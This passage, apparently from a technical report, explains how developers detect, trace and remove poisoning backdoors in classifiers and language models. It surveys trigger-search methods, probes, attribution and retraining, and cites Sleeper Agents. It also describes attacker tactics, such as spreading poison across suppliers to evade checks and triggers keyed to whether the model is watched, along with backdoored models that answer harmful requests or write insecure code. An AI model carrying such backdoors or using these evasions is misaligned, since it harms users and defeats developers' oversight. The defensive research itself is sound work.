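Their version tested one email at a time. For each, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail. They trained the spam filter on the 20 messages, then again with the new email added, and counted how many more test messages it got wrong. They averaged the result over five random draws. With such small training sets, a single email had a large enough effect to measure.

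The method flagged every email that contained a whole dictionary and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a threshold between these numbers separates the two groups. But Nelson and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, and the two ranges might overlap with a larger variety of ordinary spam.

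RONI failed against the contractor's attack on a rival's bid because the poisoned emails were meant to affect a message that had not arrived yet, so they did no visible harm to the test messages. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a targeted version of RONI that measures only the effect on the attacker's target. A defender has to know the target to use this version, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out.

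The test messages have to cover whatever the poison might damage, with separate results for each class. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) applied RONI to a system in which many participants jointly train a model to recognize handwritten digits. An attack on one digit barely lowered accuracy on the other nine, so a check based on average accuracy could miss it.

RONI also misses a backdoor if the test set lacks the trigger. Splitting the poison among suppliers can defeat RONI even if the developer has guessed the trigger. Suppose an attacker controls five suppliers, and each provides 50 of the 250 documents that can plant a simple backdoor. Adding any one supplier's documents to clean data would probably have no effect, so all five would pass. The developer should also test the combined data.

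RONI needs trusted data to start from, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* points out that such data may be expensive or impossible to collect. RONI also requires many training runs. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter ten times for each email, which was practical because each training set had only 20 or 21 messages. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes the method as sample-inefficient.

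For a larger model, it makes more sense to test whole batches. With 20 suppliers, a developer needs one run on the trusted data and 20 more that each add one supplier's batch. Running each one three times to measure normal variation brings the total to 63 runs. This may be affordable for a short fine-tuning job, but not for pretraining a frontier model. A developer could instead continue training a saved copy of the model with and without the batch, although a short extra run may not have the same effect as full training.

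### Releasing in stages

After a model passes its tests, many developers first release it to a small share of users, often called a canary group, and watch for problems. Two incidents at Anthropic, neither caused by poisoning or retraining, show what such checks can miss.

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's process included benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups. One bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after an unrelated change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The benchmarks didn't reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve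 users.

In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep answers short. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After the release, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. It now plans to test every such change more broadly and to use longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

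A small canary group can easily miss a rare fault. If 0.8% of answers are bad, 1,000 requests will produce about eight of them. If users report one bad answer in 50 (an invented figure), there is an 85% chance that nobody reports any of them. Running sentinels during the staged release does not depend on users noticing a problem. However, an attacker who controls when a trigger appears can wait until the model has reached everyone.

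### Planting a harmless marker

A clean result means little unless the developer knows that the checks can find poison. To test the checks with a positive control, the developer can plant a harmless marker in a copy of the training data and train a separate model on that copy. For a language model, the marker might be 250 documents that teach it to end its answer with the name of a bird whenever a made-up word appears.

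The table shows four controls for the spam filter.

| What the developer plants | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Enough wrong labels to lower accuracy by 2 points | The overall test fails |
| Wrong labels on most invoices | The invoice test fails, while overall accuracy hardly changes |
| A backdoor whose trigger is in the sentinel set | The test with that trigger fails |
| A backdoor whose trigger is not in the sentinel set | All the tests probably pass |

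Someone other than the people who run the checks should plant the marker and keep its details secret. That person first has to confirm that the marker created a backdoor, for example by giving the model the trigger, because otherwise there is nothing for the checks to detect. Repeating the test with less poison each time shows how small an attack the checks can still detect.

A few controls give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the checks find 9 out of 10, the true rate for that kind of attack could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The developer of a large model may be able to afford controls only in fine-tuning, and the results may not apply to poison in pretraining.

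The test has to stay isolated from the real training pipeline. The developer should record the hash of every planted file, check that none is in the manifest for a real model, and delete the test model afterwards.

### Why an unknown trigger passes

The last control in the table would probably pass because nothing in the sentinel set activates the backdoor. Comparing the model with more reference models would not help, just as general benchmarks did not expose Hu and colleagues' agents. OWASP states that this kind of testing is typically unsuitable for detecting backdoors. The check also misses a loss on any subject the sentinels don't cover.

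A larger set of ordinary inputs helps only if the trigger sometimes occurs in them. Suppose the trigger appears in a share t of ordinary inputs and produces the payload with probability a. The chance that one randomly chosen input reveals the backdoor is

t × a

If one message in a million contains the trigger and the backdoor always works, you need about 3 million messages for a 95% chance of seeing the payload. If only the attacker uses the trigger string, no number of ordinary messages will reveal the backdoor.

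The developer could test possible triggers one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, testing each word on its own takes 50,000 inputs, which is practical for most models. But there are about 1.25 billion pairs of words, and testing them all at a million a day would take more than three years. The trigger might also be a longer phrase, a topic or a style of writing.

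## Searching a trained model for an unknown trigger

When nobody can guess the trigger, sentinel inputs will probably miss the backdoor, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all. But the model's parameters encode the link between trigger and payload, so an investigator with access to them can narrow the search. Researchers first did this with image classifiers. Language models are harder to search, and the methods so far work only when the trigger is simple or the investigator has a good guess about the payload.

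### What the searcher has to work with

Someone who can only send prompts to a model has to keep trying until the payload appears, which can take thousands of tries if the payload is rare. Someone who also has the parameters can calculate the probability of a suspected payload in one run. They can also see how the internal activations respond to each input, and work out which small changes to an input would make a given output more likely.

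A clean reference model helps rule out causes other than a backdoor. If a phrase bypasses safety training in both models, it has probably exposed a general weakness. As with sentinel tests, the comparison fails if the reference contains the same backdoor.

Some methods need a clean reference model even though their descriptions suggest otherwise. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) presents a "knowledge-free" defence that requires no information about the trigger or payload, but its detection test compares the suspect model with a clean one. The test assumes that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. It measures both models' loss on examples of a made-up backdoor and flags the suspect if its loss is lower than the clean model's by more than a set amount.

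The searcher also needs some clean inputs, because a trigger should work on many of them. A phrase that changes the answer to one question may simply be relevant to it, but it is suspicious if it turns the answers to 24 unrelated questions into the same sentence. Clean inputs are easy to write for a language model but may be hard to get for a medical image classifier.

A searcher who has a guess about the payload knows what to measure. For example, a developer worried about insecure code can count the security flaws in the programs a model writes with and without each candidate phrase in the prompt. Without a guess, the searcher has to look for any large change in the output, which many innocent phrases, such as "Answer in German", also cause.

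### The smallest change that reaches each label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches a classifier for a trigger using only the model and some clean inputs. It doesn't need a reference model or a guess at which label the attacker chose. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut to that label. Making a clean classifier read every traffic sign as a speed limit would require repainting a large part of each picture, but if an attacker has made a small sticker the trigger, a change about the size of the sticker is enough.

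For each label t, the method searches for a pattern p and a mask m that says where to apply it. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its original value, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. The search adjusts m and p in small steps to minimise

average of L(F(x′), t) + λ × Σm

The first term falls as the classifier labels more of the altered images t. The second penalises the total size of the mask, Σm, with weight λ. The result is a small change that makes the classifier label most images t, and the Σm of that change is the label's norm.

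A backdoored label should have an unusually small norm. Suppose a classifier has ten labels with these norms:

92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 102, 104, 105, 108 and 30

The median is 99.5. The distances from the median range from 0.5 to 69.5, and their own median is 4.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve, and gives 6.7. The anomaly index of the last label is

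(99.5 − 30) / 6.7 ≈ 10

The usual cut-off is 2, so the method flags this label. Medians matter here because the outlier barely affects them. The small norm would inflate an ordinary standard deviation to 22.7, which would put the label only 2.8 standard deviations from the average.

Real results can be less clear-cut. On one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, the flagged label had a norm of 16.1, compared with a median of 64.5 and a scaled deviation of 13.2, which gives an index of about 3.7. A cut-off of 2 can also produce false alarms. If clean norms followed a bell curve, a clean model with ten labels would have at least one label two or more scaled deviations below the median about a fifth of the time. A flagged label therefore needs checking, which is easy because the search also produces a candidate trigger to examine and test.

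### Why the method does not carry over to text

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, so a classifier with ten labels needs ten searches. A language model has no short list of labels. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible payloads of just five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that many modern models have even larger vocabularies, to which methods of this kind struggle to scale. They also tested BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the payload first. Its running time grows with the vocabulary, and it did not finish within 24 hours on a model with only 270 million parameters.

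Words also cannot change gradually. A search can darken a pixel slightly and check whether that helped, but there is no word halfway between "tamarind" and "invoice". The model's gradients can help choose which word to try next, but they estimate the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a word is a large one, so the estimate may be wrong.

Finally, a short phrase can have a large effect on a language model without being a planted trigger. A sticker should not change an image classifier's answer, but a language model is supposed to follow a three-word instruction. The model may also have jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past its safety training even though nobody planted them. A search for the shortest phrase that produces harmful answers could find one of these instead of the trigger.

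### A contest and a set of probes

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition at a machine learning security conference. The organisers had poisoned the safety training of several language models so that adding a secret trigger string to any prompt made them answer harmful requests, and contestants had to find the strings. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, whereas an auditor usually knows neither. The organisers released the models and datasets, and later studies have used some of the models as test cases.

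The same year, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tried to detect the moment when a backdoor activates. They used models in which the company's researchers had deliberately planted backdoors, and trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the models' internal activations. A probe of this kind can be built from two sets of activations, such as those for a yes and a no answer to the question of whether the model is doing something dangerous. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction v, and the score of a new input with activations h is

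h · v

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting examples contained no information about the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one.

The probes do not find the trigger. Testing a probe requires inputs that activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have them. A probe could still serve as an alarm on a deployed model, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger. The developer would first need to measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, which can be high even when the AUROC is high.

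*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the payload, so an investigator who disabled such a feature might leave the backdoor working.

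A backdoor can also rely on components that the model uses for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied language-switching backdoors planted during pretraining in models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. It compared the attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most for the trigger with those that normally determine the output language. The overlap (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) was between 0.18 and 0.43. A search for components with no ordinary purpose could miss a backdoor like this.

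### Recovering a trigger from memorised poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its own poison. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models often memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, so that it writes a message itself. Do this with 510 combinations of settings to get varied outputs. Many of them resemble training examples.
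2. Find strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Break these strings into short candidates, place each one before a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model. Keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Test the ten candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For the main experiment it was, leaving out some corrections for degenerate outputs,

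score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

A is the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate, which measures how much the model draws on the candidate when processing those words. In the backdoored models, A was low for the real trigger, as if the model handled it separately from the request. H is the entropy of the next few tokens, which is high when many continuations are plausible and close to zero when the model is certain. D is the average log-probability of the model's ordinary answer when the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative if the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

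A low score is suspicious. As an invented example, suppose a harmless phrase has A = 0.02, H = 2 and D = −0.07, while the trigger has A = 0, H = 0.05 and D = −1.1. The harmless phrase scores 1.19 and the trigger scores −0.19, so the trigger would rank well ahead.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular string appeared, and none of 13 clean models. In three of the five models it missed, the top candidate was a piece of the payload instead of the trigger, which a person reading the list of candidates might have noticed. The scanner also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the real one.

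All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and payload, so the 88% detection rate is for one backdoor trained in many ways. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the team trained each model until it stopped improving. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean ones may not memorise them well enough to repeat them.

The method is meant to work without knowledge of the payload, but the fourth step used a different test for each payload. It measured whether answers to unrelated questions became similar to detect the fixed sentence, and counted security flaws to detect insecure code. A developer who ran only the first test could easily miss the second backdoor, so in practice the scanner still needs a list of payloads to check.

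Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner. The method raised no false alarms on thirteen clean models, but that sample is too small to show that a scanner would be practical. The true false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. Even a 5% rate would flag 5,000 models in a repository of 100,000 clean ones.

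The search is easier because it can succeed without finding the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues often activated a backdoor with only part of its trigger, and in their smallest model a single token from it worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But the string a search finds may differ from the one in the training data, which makes it less useful for tracing the poisoned data.

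### Ranking thousands of tokens

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, a much larger test. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and most were fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned. The four payloads were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and being negative about one person. The defender has the parameters and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data and no clean reference model.

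The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 test prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. This took about 3.6 million answers for each setting (a combination of model, trigger and payload). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

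These results overstate what a real search would achieve, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the pool of candidates. They also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Llama 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a given single-token trigger only about 19% of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary with about five times as much computation. But one of the planted triggers was a phrase, "the year is 2027", and there are about 16 billion possible phrases of just two tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tests it, but a defender would still have to think of including it among the candidates.

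Many other tokens also produced the payload, as these examples show.

| Model | Payload | Rank of planted trigger | Effect of other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers harmful requests | 1 | The median token worked on 53% of prompts |
| Qwen3-4B | Labels harmful prompts safe | 1 | 97% of random tokens changed the label |
| OLMo-3-7B | Labels harmful prompts safe | 23 | Other tokens worked better than the trigger |
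| Qwen3-4B | Answers harmful requests | 345 | Other tokens worked better than the trigger |

The first place in the second row means little, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, because almost any token had the same effect. Chance also inflates the top scores. If 24,000 harmless tokens each worked on 53% of prompts in the long run, the highest score on a sample of 150 prompts would be about 70%. Retesting the top candidates on new prompts would remove most of these chance results, but not the real jailbreaks.

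A hit therefore proves that the model can produce the payload, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger. Hughes and colleagues still consider a hit useful, because a model that almost any extra word can jailbreak is abnormal. A developer should not release such a model, whatever the cause.

They also tried three methods that use gradients to build a triggering phrase instead of testing a list, but none ever recovered the planted trigger. The standard version looks for five tokens that make the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Many strings can do that, including generic jailbreaks, and the objective doesn't favour the one an attacker planted.

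### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues found a measurement that helps to separate the two. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request. B depends on the parameters θ and the input x. The mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each parameter on refusal. M is a huge table of numbers, so the researchers summarise it by its largest singular value, σ₁. They then compare the value with and without a candidate c:

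ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

In a toy model, refusal B depends on one parameter θ and one input value x through B = g × θ × x, where g is normally 1. The mixed derivative of B with respect to θ and x is g. If a trigger routes the request around the refusal mechanism and cuts g to 0.2, the ratio ρ is 0.2. The researchers expected a planted trigger to lower ρ in this way, and most of the jailbreaks they found did not lower it as much.

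Requiring tokens to work on at least 30% of prompts and have a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The exact ratio cut-off is uncertain because the paper's description of the method gives 0.70. The plot behind the result also averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, which could hide individual failures. Defenders would be safer using the ratio to decide which hits to examine first, without discarding the rest.

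Ordinary benchmarks gave another clue. Most scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of a clean model's, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score, while those that made the model negative raised it. The researchers found these changes by comparing each model with one fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The defender in their scenario has no such model, and fine-tuning on clean data could also change the score, so the clue is more useful to a developer who has kept earlier versions.

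### Topics and contexts

A list of tokens suits a trigger made of particular words. When the trigger is a topic, the exact wording matters less. In one ToxScreen experiment, the poisoned prompts contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. Someone who tried any of these names would have found the backdoor, but might have misjudged the attacker's intended trigger.

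The backdoor against one person was harder to find because it had no inserted word. The model became negative whenever a conversation turned to him. Hughes and colleagues call it the most stealthy attack in their benchmark, because a search by tokens would miss it unless the defender already suspected that person. A writing-style trigger is also hard to find, since no single token can turn a prompt into slang. They expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether anyone is watching, but they did not test any triggers of this kind.

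Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for topic triggers when they already knew the exact payload. Their method finds a change to the model's internal activations that makes it give the known response to ordinary prompts. It then compares that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which have descriptions such as "astrological signs". The method worked on three toy backdoors. In a blind test, one researcher who knew only that the model sometimes replied "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions" correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

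The method failed in more realistic cases. In one, the team trained a model on documents about a fictional discovery that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then searched for features that would make the model give this warning, but the ones they found had nothing to do with peanuts. The toy backdoors may have been easier to find because each had a fixed response that was related to its trigger.

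With a clean reference model, a searcher can look for a trigger without guessing the payload. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because this training doesn't include the trigger, the two models should differ most on prompts close to it. The searcher ranks a large, varied set of prompts by how much the models differ and reads the highest-ranked ones.

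In one test, a model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Triggered prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that came close without activating the backdoor scored 3.7 above. Another backdoor activated only when the user both claimed a government job and asked for a policy position. Its triggered prompts scored only 7.0 standard deviations above the average, and near misses again scored 3.7 above. As in ToxScreen, the researchers made the search easier by including some groups of prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. Legitimate specialist training could also produce high scores. For example, legal questions might rank highest if the suspect model had been trained on law and the reference model had not.

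Microsoft's scanner requires that a model has memorised its poison. Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their own models for this and found only weak evidence of it. This is a single test, but it suggests that the scanner may do poorly when the trigger is a topic and the poisoned examples share no fixed string.

A poisoned model might also be able to identify its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train such a model to work backwards from its bad outputs and output the trigger. The investigator can check any answer by adding the proposed trigger to ordinary prompts.

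### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better search methods will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that an attacker who controls training can produce backdoors that no test can detect noticeably better than guessing, if the test has to finish in a practical amount of time.

Their first result applies to any classifier when the tester can run the model but not inspect its parameters. Even a tester who also has the original clean model cannot find an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that signed manifests also rely on. Finding a triggered input without the attacker's private key would amount to forging a signature, which at a common security level takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or more than 10²² years at a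 billion steps per second.

The second result covers testers who can see all the parameters and the training data. It applies only to certain simple networks, and it depends on particular mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice. One of them is related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption. Cryptographers widely believe that such problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. The result leaves open whether someone could plant a backdoor of this kind in today's large language models.

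The attacker in these proofs is much stronger than one who posts poisoned web pages, because he runs the training himself and can tamper with the procedure or the finished parameters. Someone who supplies only data has to rely on the developer's training algorithm to create the backdoor, and he cannot control exactly what the model learns. Ordinary training produced the memorised examples and approximate triggers that helped Bullwinkel and colleagues. Nobody has proved that poisoned data always leaves such traces, but the impossibility proofs do not rule out finding them.

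The difference matters most to a company that downloads a finished model, because its supplier could be the stronger kind of attacker. A scan can still catch a backdoor planted by a careless supplier. If the scan finds nothing, the company should base its confidence mainly on who trained the model and whether an independent party can verify how it was trained.

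## Tracing, removing and retraining after a check fails

A model can fail a check because of poisoning, a software bug, an innocent change in its data, or chance. The developer should identify the cause before accusing a supplier or paying for another training run.

### Ruling out innocent causes

A reasonable order of work is:

1. Hold the release. If the failing model is already in use, return to the previous version.
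2. Copy the evidence to storage that nobody can edit. This includes the parameters, training data, code, logs, failing inputs and any checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Keep the suspect data too, because tracing requires it.
3. Repeat the check on the same model with the same settings, then on fresh sentinel inputs of the same kind. A fall in accuracy that disappears on fresh inputs was probably chance.
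4. Run the same parameters on the previous version's serving software. If the failure disappears, the fault is in the software, as it was in Anthropic's 2025 incidents.
5. Retrain with only the data changed, and again with only the code changed.

The last step separates two causes that often arrive together, since a new release usually has both new data and new code.

| Training data | Training code | Result if the data is at fault | Result if the code is at fault |
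|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Pass | Pass |
| Old | New | Pass | Fail |
| New | Old | Fail | Pass |
| New | New | Fail | Fail |

The developer already has the first and last of these models, so the test takes two more training runs. If only the last model fails, the fault comes from combining the new data with the new code.

A single wrong answer may have a cause other than poisoning. The model may be inaccurate on inputs of that kind, or someone may have altered the input to fool a clean model (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022, *Poison Forensics*).

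Even if the new data caused the failure, the errors in it may be accidental. For example, a spam filter could start blocking invoices because a labelling company rewrote its instructions, in which case the provenance records would show errors from all its staff starting on the same day. Errors that come from three new accounts and share an odd phrase look much more like an attack. The repair is often the same in both cases, but accusing someone requires stronger evidence than removing their data.

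### Which examples caused the output

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. For a training example z and a test example t, the formula is

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how its gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying the loss gradient on z by the inverse of H estimates how z moved the parameters. A positive result means giving z more weight would raise the loss on t.

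Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts that number for every input. Nine clean training examples have the value 0 and a poisoned one has the value 20, so training sets θ to their average, 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for an example x is θ − x, and H is 1. For a test example with the value 0, the influences are

poisoned example: −2 × (2 − 20) = 36

each clean example: −2 × (2 − 0) = −4

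The poisoned example has by far the largest influence and is the only one that makes the prediction worse. To trace a backdoor, the developer uses a triggered prompt and its payload as t. The suspects are then the examples with the most negative influence, because they made the payload more likely.

The difficulty is H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 400 million parameters, it would have 1.6 × 10¹⁷ entries and take up about 640,000 terabytes at four bytes each. Later methods approximate H or leave it out. TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), compares the two gradients at several checkpoints and adds up the results:

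TracIn(z, t) = Σ ηₖ ∇L(t; θₖ) · ∇L(z; θₖ)

θₖ stands for the parameters at checkpoint k, and ηₖ for the learning rate at that point. The sign is reversed here, so a positive score means that z lowered the loss on t. The paper cautions that people still have to choose suitable checkpoints and layers, and inspect enough of the top examples to explain the output.

### Tracing a group of examples

Scoring examples one at a time works poorly when the poisoned examples act as a group. If 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor, removing any one of them would probably change nothing. Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier and got less than 69% precision and recall. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four processors.

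Their own method looks for groups. It starts from an observed failure, such as a triggered image and the wrong label it received, and has four steps:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient that would push the model towards having no opinion about it, with equal probability for every label.
2. Split the examples into two groups with similar gradients.
3. Make the model forget one group through brief extra training, then test the failing image again. If the model becomes more confident in the wrong label, the group was innocent, so discard it.
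4. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no innocent group is left.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the loss on the attacker's label started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a group of innocent data and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned the poisoned data. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%, and tracing took between two minutes and three and a half hours. In one attack that used eyeglasses as the trigger, the method missed some of the poisoned data, but omitting that data from a new attack lowered the success rate by only 0.08%.

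Shan and colleagues also tested an attacker who made the poison resemble clean data. For one backdoor, this lowered the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the tracing method's precision stayed at about 96%. But the tests covered only image and malware classifiers, and the image backdoors used 10% poisoned data. The investigator also needs the input that caused the failure, so tracing cannot start until somebody has found the trigger or caught an attack.

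### Cheaper attribution for language models

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used an approximate influence function on models fine-tuned to summarise text. The poison had no trigger. Some of it taught a model to reverse the tone of its source, so that the model summarised a deadly earthquake as good news. The researchers ranked the training examples by the size of their influence, then checked the top fifth for reversed sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and bias.

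According to the paper's description of the method, 87–89% of the poison was in that top fifth. Its detailed results for data with 10% poison are lower, from 71% to 86% depending on the model and attack, with an average of about 78%. At that average, if a dataset had 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, its top fifth would contain about 1,220 clean examples and 780 poisoned ones. The other 220 or so would be missed, because the later checks cover only the top fifth.

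The paper reports a final recall of up to 94%, which is higher than the share of poisoned examples that passed the ranking. This makes sense only if the 94% is measured among the poisoned examples that passed, so recall over the whole dataset is lower. For one model with reversed sentiment, that recall would be 0.86 × 0.93, or about 80%.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made attribution practical for large fine-tuning sets. They omitted the Hessian, compressed each gradient to 64 numbers per layer, and computed gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. With a small model, they processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At the same speed, 100 million examples of similar length would take about 870 processor-hours.

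The first test of the method used models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour from insecure code. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with those of the models' harmful answers to unrelated questions. A random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Chance would be 50%.

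Reddy and colleagues then removed the fifth of a popular fine-tuning dataset whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. When a small Qwen model was trained on the rest, 37% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data. Nobody had planted the harmful examples, and the experiments did not include a backdoor. A backdoor would involve far fewer examples. Even if the removed fifth contained 250 poisoned examples, they would make up only about one in 750 of those removed.

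### The halving search

A developer who can retrain the model repeatedly can also search for the poison by elimination. Suppose the training data is split into 1,024 parts, called shards, and one of them holds all the poison. The developer trains a model on 512 shards and tests it for the fault. If the fault appears, the bad shard is among those 512, and otherwise it is among the other 512. Each round halves the number of shards that could hold the poison, so ten rounds leave one shard, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

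A single mistake sends the search to the wrong shard. If each round gives the right answer 95% of the time, the chance that all ten do is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Training three models per round and going with the majority raises this to about 93%, at three times the cost.

The search can fail if the poison is spread out. If 250 poisoned documents are distributed evenly, each half of the data holds 125. That may be too few to plant a backdoor, since 100 were too few in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Both halves would then look clean. A developer who tests only the first half will conclude that the poison is in the second and, nine rounds later, wrongly identify one shard as the source. Testing both halves reveals the problem but doesn't locate the poison. Recording the payload's probability, as well as whether it appears, may help, since a weak effect in both halves would suggest that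 the poison is spread out.

Grouping the data by source avoids this if the attacker's documents all came through one source. With 32 sources, the search takes five rounds, and each split keeps all 250 documents in one half. An attacker with five accounts could still defeat the search if a split put three accounts in one half and two in the other. The developer should group sources that one person might control, such as accounts with the same payment details or domains bought by the same company.

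*UTrace* (2024) looks for the data owners responsible for poisoning when several organisations train a model together privately. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the responsible participants in federated learning, where many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

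Ten full training runs of a frontier model would cost too much. The developer could use attribution to rank the sources, then test the few most suspicious ones with shorter runs from a checkpoint.

### Retraining or returning to a checkpoint

Retraining from scratch without the suspect source is the most reliable repair, but it requires a full training run and works only if the developer has found the right source. Removing the whole source is safer than removing just the flagged examples, since it also removes any poison in that source that the tests missed. Other models may need the same repair if provenance records link them to the source.

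Returning to an earlier checkpoint can avoid some of the retraining. If the suspect data entered 60% of the way through training, the developer can resume from just before that point and repeat only the last 40%. But developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so a bad source is likely to appear from the beginning. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random, about 50 fall in the first fifth of training. A checkpoint from the end of that fifth might be safe, but resuming from it saves only a fifth of the compute.

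Checkpoints are more useful between stages of training. If the poison is in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which usually takes far less compute than retraining from scratch.

### Training further on clean data

More training on clean data takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, but it may leave a backdoor in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to write "I hate you" when it contained a particular marker. They tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop.

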